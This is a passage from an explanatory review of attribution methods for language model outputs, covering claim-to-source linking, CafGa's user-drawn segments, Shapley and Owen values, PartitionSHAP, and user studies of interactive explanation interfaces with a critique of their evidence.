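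Many readers may not select a passage at all. In a user study of several chat systems, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people rarely looked at the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one, yet most satisfaction scores were above 4. A survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also found that people think it is important to judge the accuracy of AI answers but don't check them consistently. A tool's design can affect how much people check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), this depended on whether the tool showed its uncertainty for single tokens, for relations or for the whole output.

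### Marking phrases in advance

If readers rarely ask for explanations, software can mark the phrases it can explain, so that readers only have to choose among them. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarize medical notes, split each summary into small claims and link the claims to passages in the notes. Moving the pointer over a claim highlights the linked passage. An invented claim may have no link, or may link to a passage that contradicts it.

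In a test of this, 20 people answered questions about summaries and notes. When the summary contained errors, 70% of the answers were correct with the links and 12.5% without them, and the average time fell from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. For summaries that experts had checked, accuracy rose from 75% to 90%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit for faulty summaries is large, but the questions directed people to the errors, and someone reading without a question might never point to the faulty phrase.

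Experts judged 129 of the 159 links completely correct. The researchers say that the links may not reflect how the model produced the summary, so they are supporting evidence, as in LAQuer.

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader choose in two steps. The reader clicks on a sentence in an answer about scientific papers, then picks one of the separate claims the interface splits it into. The interface then shows passages that support or contradict that claim, from all the papers cited in the answer and sometimes from papers that those papers cite.

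The researchers had 15 people review one claim with this interface and another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. Afterward, participants rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. This suggests that the interface helps people understand the evidence for a claim. But the researchers assigned the claims and tested all the features together, so the study doesn't show whether readers would pick the right claims themselves or how much the splitting contributed.

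The search behind LAQuer can also run without a reader choosing the passage. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) adapted its prompt to check reports written by teams of AI agents. Their software samples sentences and looks for supporting passages in the material the agent received. It then checks that the passages together entail the sentence, and tries again if they don't. It can also report that a sentence has no support, which the original prompt did not allow. The passages agreed with human annotations for 75% of the relevant sentences. By following the passages back from one agent to the next, the researchers traced 84.7% of the errors in one system's final reports to the agent that assembled the reports. Automatic checking suits developers who want to know where a system goes wrong, because they need a sample of all its errors, not just the ones readers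 notice.

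## Letting the user redraw the segments

A reader who highlights a sentence decides which part of the output to explain, but software still divides the input into sources. CafGa, which Boyle and colleagues presented in September 2025, lets the user redraw those divisions. Making an explanation takes six steps:

1. The user writes a prompt and marks the part that should receive scores. The rest, such as the question, never changes.
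2. The user chooses a test that turns each answer into true or false, for example whether it contains the word "no".
3. The user starts from words, sentences or paragraphs, then drags the pointer over any phrase that should be a separate segment. Segments can't overlap.
4. The software removes random sets of segments and collects ten new answers to each altered prompt. The share of answers that pass the test is the model score.
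5. The software fits a linear surrogate model to these scores, which gives each segment an estimated Shapley value. The interface shows the values as colors.
6. Deletion and insertion curves show how well the ranking of the segments matches changes in the answer.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are segments and the winnings are the model score. Imagine adding the segments to an empty input one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of segment i is the average change in the score at the moment when i joins:

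φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of segments, S runs over every set of segments that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the score when the input contains only S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the segments in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose the question is "Can the city replace all six rusty beams this year?" and the input has two segments, the budget sentence and the price sentence:

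| Segments in the input | Share of answers that say no |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Budget | 0.4 |
| Price | 0.3 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Adding the budget first raises the score by 0.2, and adding the price then raises it by 0.6. Adding the price first raises the score by 0.1, and adding the budget then raises it by 0.7. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.45 for the budget and 0.35 for the price, and they sum to 0.8, the whole change from 0.2 to 1.0. Leave-one-out would give 0.7 and 0.6, a total of 1.3. If a fact appears twice, and either copy alone raises the score by 0.6 while the second adds nothing, each copy gets a Shapley value of 0.3. Leave-one-out would give each copy zero.

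The drawback is the number of combinations, which is 4 for two segments, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for 20. *Shapley in Context* (2026) calls this a notable limitation and suggests grouping features to reduce the number. CafGa uses KernelSHAP, which tries only a sample of the combinations, by default at most 2n + 2,048 for n segments. For 100 separate words, that could mean 2,248 altered prompts and, at ten answers per prompt, 22,480 answers. CafGa's interactive version limits the sample to what it can process in a reasonable waiting time.

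Redrawing the segments can also change the scores of segments that the user didn't touch. Suppose the question doesn't mention six beams, so the model says no only if it has three facts: the number of rusty beams, the budget and the price. Each fact then gets a third of the credit. If the user merges the budget and the price into one segment, each of the two resulting segments gets half. The score for the number of beams rises from 0.33 to 0.50, although the model hasn't changed.

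*More Than Words* (2021) describes two ways to score a group of tokens. One adds up the tokens' scores, and the other removes the whole group at once and computes its score directly. CafGa uses the second method, which gives the merged segment in this example a score of 0.50. Adding up the tokens' scores would give 0.67.

### A restaurant with one dish

Boyle and colleagues show how a developer might use the tool. GPT-4o mini receives descriptions of a restaurant and a customer and must say whether it recommends the restaurant. The customer's favorite food is beef, and the restaurant is popular with meat lovers. But its only dish is steak tartare, and the customer won't eat raw meat. The model correctly answers no, and the developer wants to know whether it used the fact that the restaurant serves nothing else.

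When the segments were sentences, the two highest-scoring ones contained the necessary facts but also a lot of other text. The developer therefore separated out phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish". These phrases got high scores, and the fidelity score, which measures the area on the perturbation curve, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

The area under the curve is likely to increase whenever a user isolates the decisive words, because the horizontal axis counts words rather than segments. Suppose a text has 100 words, and removing one 20-word sentence changes the answer completely. If the curve climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 over those 20 words and stays there, the area is 0.90. If the user isolates the four words that matter, the curve reaches 1 after four words and the area is 0.98. The increase reflects a real improvement, since the explanation now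 points to fewer words.

The developer in the example concludes that the model followed the correct reasoning, but the scores can't show this. "Signature and only dish" is one segment, so its score doesn't show whether the model relied on "only" or "signature". Separate scores for "tartare" and "raw meat" also don't show that the model connected the two. A more direct test would be to edit the text so that the restaurant also serves well-done steak, then ask again.

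### Ten people make explanations and four judge them

Ten people took part in the first stage of the user study. Six had experience with machine learning and four did not, and none had worked with attribution explanations before. After an introductory video, each person used CafGa on five types of task, then rated it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Novices | Experts |
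|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Easy to learn | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Enjoyable to use | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Functions are well integrated | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Helpful in understanding the model | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The novices had more trouble with the tool than the experts did, mainly because they first had to learn the concepts behind it, but they rated it more helpful. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the model, not whether the novices understood it correctly.

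In the second stage, four other people who work with AI compared explanations in ten groups. Each group had one explanation from the first stage, one from MExGen, which divides text by fixed rules, and one from PartitionSHAP. The judges chose the one that told them most about the model's logic and whether its answer was correct. The table shows how often they chose each kind, in percent:

| Task | Made by a person | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
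|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | 63 | 38 | 0 |
| Positive or negative reviews (Yelp) | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Prompts with errors in their examples | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Questions about a long article (BARQA) | 63 | 38 | 0 |
| All tasks | 64 | 28 | 8 |

Boyle and colleagues suggest that people did best on HotpotQA because its texts contain many facts in separate clauses, which are easy for a person to mark. That makes sense, but there are too few choices to compare tasks. Four judges and ten groups give at most 40 choices, and 63% probably means five choices out of eight. One different choice would have changed it to 50% or 75%.

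The overall preference is harder to explain by chance. If the choices were random and independent, each kind of explanation would get about a third of them, and a 64% share would be very unlikely. But the choices came from only four people with similar backgrounds, so other judges might have different preferences.

A larger study would still measure preference rather than accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people can't assess faithfulness, because it concerns the model's internal reasoning. They may prefer the explanation that best matches how they would have answered the question. If the model had used a shortcut, such as refusing every restaurant that serves only one dish, a faithful explanation might look less convincing than a wrong one. The study would have been more useful if it had also compared the fidelity scores of the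 three kinds of explanation.

### How PartitionSHAP forms its groups

PartitionSHAP starts by building a tree of neighboring words. *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a Chinese blog post about the source code, traces this process on the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The program scores each possible merger of neighbors and joins the best pair. It joins "What" with "a", "great" with "movie", "if" with "you" and "have" with "no", and keeps merging until a single group contains the whole sentence.

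The program then works down the tree, splitting the groups with the largest effects first and scoring the parts. The documentation of SHAP, the software library that includes PartitionSHAP, calls these scores Owen values. They are a version of Shapley values that considers only the combinations the tree allows. With a balanced tree, the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially. For 20 tokens, the square is 400, while 2²⁰ is about a million.

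The program also limits how many times it runs the model. When it reaches the limit, it divides the score of any unsplit group equally among the group's tokens. In the example, "great" and "movie" get 3.89 each, and the six tokens of "if you have no taste." get −0.17 each, so a reader can't tell whether "no" or "taste" lowered the score.

The boundaries therefore depend on the merging rule and on when the program stops, so they can look arbitrary. In an example from SHAP's *text plot*, a film reviewer expects many adults to "think that Bromwell High is far fetched". The program splits the title between two segments, scoring "think that Bromwell" 0.02 and "High is" −0.22. Another segment of the review has 82 tokens and by far the highest score, 1.31, but the plot doesn't show which of its words matter.

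For models that generate text, the grouping of the input can differ from one output token to the next, even within a sentence. That would make a long output hard to explain this way.

Software can also form more natural segments. *GrammarSHAP*, by Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues, groups words by grammatical structure. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which can prompt a language model to split a text into meaningful pieces without changing any words. It then estimates a Shapley value for each piece by comparing new outputs with the original. Boyle and colleagues found that people's segments looked better than those of two automatic methods, but their comparison didn't include GrammarSHAP or FeatureSHAP. A language model might draw segments that readers like as much as those drawn by people.

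### Segments that confirm a guess

A user who already has a theory about the model may draw segments that support it. In the three-fact example, someone who believes that the number of beams decided the answer could merge the budget and the price, and the score for the number of beams would rise to 0.50.

Boyle and colleagues included the deletion and insertion curves partly to protect users from this kind of confirmation bias. The curves expose some bad divisions. For example, if a user leaves the decisive words inside a long segment, the software has to remove many words before the answer changes, and fidelity falls.

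But the curves would not reveal the problem with the merged facts. The model outputs "no" only when it has all three facts, so removing any one of them changes the answer completely, and the deletion curve rises quickly whichever fact ranks first. A high fidelity score therefore shows that the top-ranked segment matters, but not that it matters more than the others.

Boyle and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because the scores and the curves both come from removing segments. If the gap left by removing a segment disrupts the model, that segment may get a high score and then do well on the deletion test for the same reason. They question whether such tests suit groups of words at all, and say that researchers need better ones.

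Random variation in the answers adds to the problem. If a model answers no 70% of the time, the share of noes in a sample of ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. If a user tries several divisions and keeps the one with the highest fidelity, its score may be partly due to luck. Collecting new answers for the final division would be a simple way to check this.

The same variation affects automatic methods that sample answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output. Some of these guarantees can fail with a language model, depending on how the software computes the values.

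### Long inputs, short answers

All five tasks in the study had answers that software could reduce to true or false. The texts could be long, but the study didn't cover explanations of long generated texts.

To explain part of the bridge summary with CafGa, a user would have to turn that part into a test, such as whether the summary contains "five new beams". Unlike in fixed-response scoring, the scores from this test would show which input segments make that phrase more likely to appear in a new summary. A summary that said "enough money for five beams" would fail the test, even though it makes the same point.

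CafGa also offers tests of meaning, such as whether an answer entails a given statement. These tests can accept answers that are worded differently, but CafGa collects only one answer per altered prompt for them, instead of ten. Each test covers only one property, so a user who wanted to explain 20 claims in a report would need 20 tests. Users can redraw the segments of the input, but not those of the output.

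### Does interaction help people check a model?

Larger experiments have compared interactive and static explanations, but not with user-drawn segments. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of showing a model's solution to a school maths problem. One was plain text. The other three showed the solution as text in separate steps, as lines of pseudo-code or as a graph, and added a summary of the problem, matching colors for each quantity and buttons to move through the steps.

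They randomly assigned students at two US universities to one of the four formats. Each student saw ten solutions, decided whether each was correct, and named the wrong step if there was one. These are the results for the 125 students in the analysis:

| Format | Correct judgments, % | Wrong step found, % | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
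| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They didn't differ significantly from one another in correct judgments, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group. An interface that just made students more suspicious would therefore have raised the first measure. Finding the wrong step is better evidence, because students can't locate an error just by being suspicious. The paper also reports the same test statistic for both measures and for time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is presumably a mistake for at least two of the three.

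The experiment can't separate the effect of interaction from the effects of the other changes, because the interactive versions also had summaries and colors, which might have helped just as much on a printed page. The students were also looking for errors in a written solution rather than reading attribution scores. The results suggest that a clearer layout helps people check a text, but they don't show that people who redraw segments get more accurate explanations.

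*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, is closer to CafGa because its users put together their own explanations. It uses a model that decides which of three candidates wrote a mystery text. The tool displays a map of authors, with those the model treats as similar placed close together. The user zooms in on an area, gets a list of writing habits that the authors there share, and can highlight examples in the texts. In the static version, software grouped the authors and described each group's style in advance.

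Three graduate students each worked on five cases with the static version and then five with the tool. The model was right in three of every five cases, and the students had to judge whether it was. These are the averages for the three students:

| Measure | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of the model | 87% | 87% |
| Confidence when the model was right (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.9 |
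| Confidence when the model was wrong (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Overlap in the style features that users chose | 3% | 38% |

Accuracy didn't improve, but the students were less confident when the model was wrong, as they should be. The confidence result rests on only six wrong predictions per version. The students also always used the tool second, after more practice and a demonstration by one of the researchers. The study didn't compare how long the two versions took. Alshomary and colleagues say the explanations are plausible but may not be faithful to the model, and suggest editing the texts to test whether the features affect its prediction.

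### What non-experts make of colored maps

Redrawing segments helps users only if they can read the resulting display. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* tested whether 18 computer science students, most with little or moderate experience of language models, could read this kind of display. ELIA has one page of attribution scores and two pages about the model's internal features, and each page includes an AI-written explanation.

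The attribution map, a grid of input and output tokens, got the lowest rating for ease of use in the study, a median of 3 out of 5. Students found it confusing and preferred displays such as a three-dimensional plot that grouped similar tasks. The paper describes this as a preference for interactive displays over static ones, but it also calls the attribution map interactive, so the students may have wanted a clearer display.

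They did well on multiple-choice questions about the displays. Novices answered 95% correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The paper concludes that the written explanations helped close the gap between the groups. They may have, but no group answered the questions without the explanations, and scores this high leave little room for differences. In interviews, students also said they had often relied on the person running the study for context.

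An automatic check confirmed 181 of 204 statements (89%) in the written explanations of the attribution maps. A novice who can't read the maps can't easily spot the unconfirmed statements.

### Automatic and user-drawn segments compared

Only some of the differences between the two approaches have experimental evidence behind them:

| | Automatic segments | User-drawn segments | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
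| Cost | Computing only | Can need fewer deletions, but each redraw needs new ones, and drawing takes time | Arithmetic for computing, no data on users' time |
| Repeatability | A fixed rule gives the same segments every time | Different people may draw different segments | Mostly argument |
| Unexpected causes | Can examine the whole input in equal detail | Most detail where the user expects a cause | Argument |
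| Readability | Can split names and phrases | Judges preferred them 64% of the time | Data, but only four judges |
| Risk of bias | The rule may suit some texts badly | Users can draw segments that fit their theory | Argument |

Boyle and colleagues do not yet offer a rule for choosing the number of segments. A user can save computation by splitting only a few sentences, but trying five divisions requires collecting five sets of answers. Software with additive token scores can regroup the same scores for each division without collecting new answers.

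The little evidence on repeatability suggests that user control may improve it. In the authorship study, people who explored the model themselves agreed more often on the relevant features than people given ready-made explanations. Three users are too few to settle the question, and they were choosing style features rather than drawing segments. A direct test would compare the scores that result when several people divide the same text.

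Users who draw their own segments are less likely to miss an unexpected cause if they start with a preset. The developer in the restaurant example first scored every sentence, then split the important ones. If a hidden instruction in one of the other sentences had changed the answer, that sentence would probably have stood out in the first round. Someone who began by isolating a few suspicious phrases and left the rest as one large segment would have learned only that something in the rest mattered.
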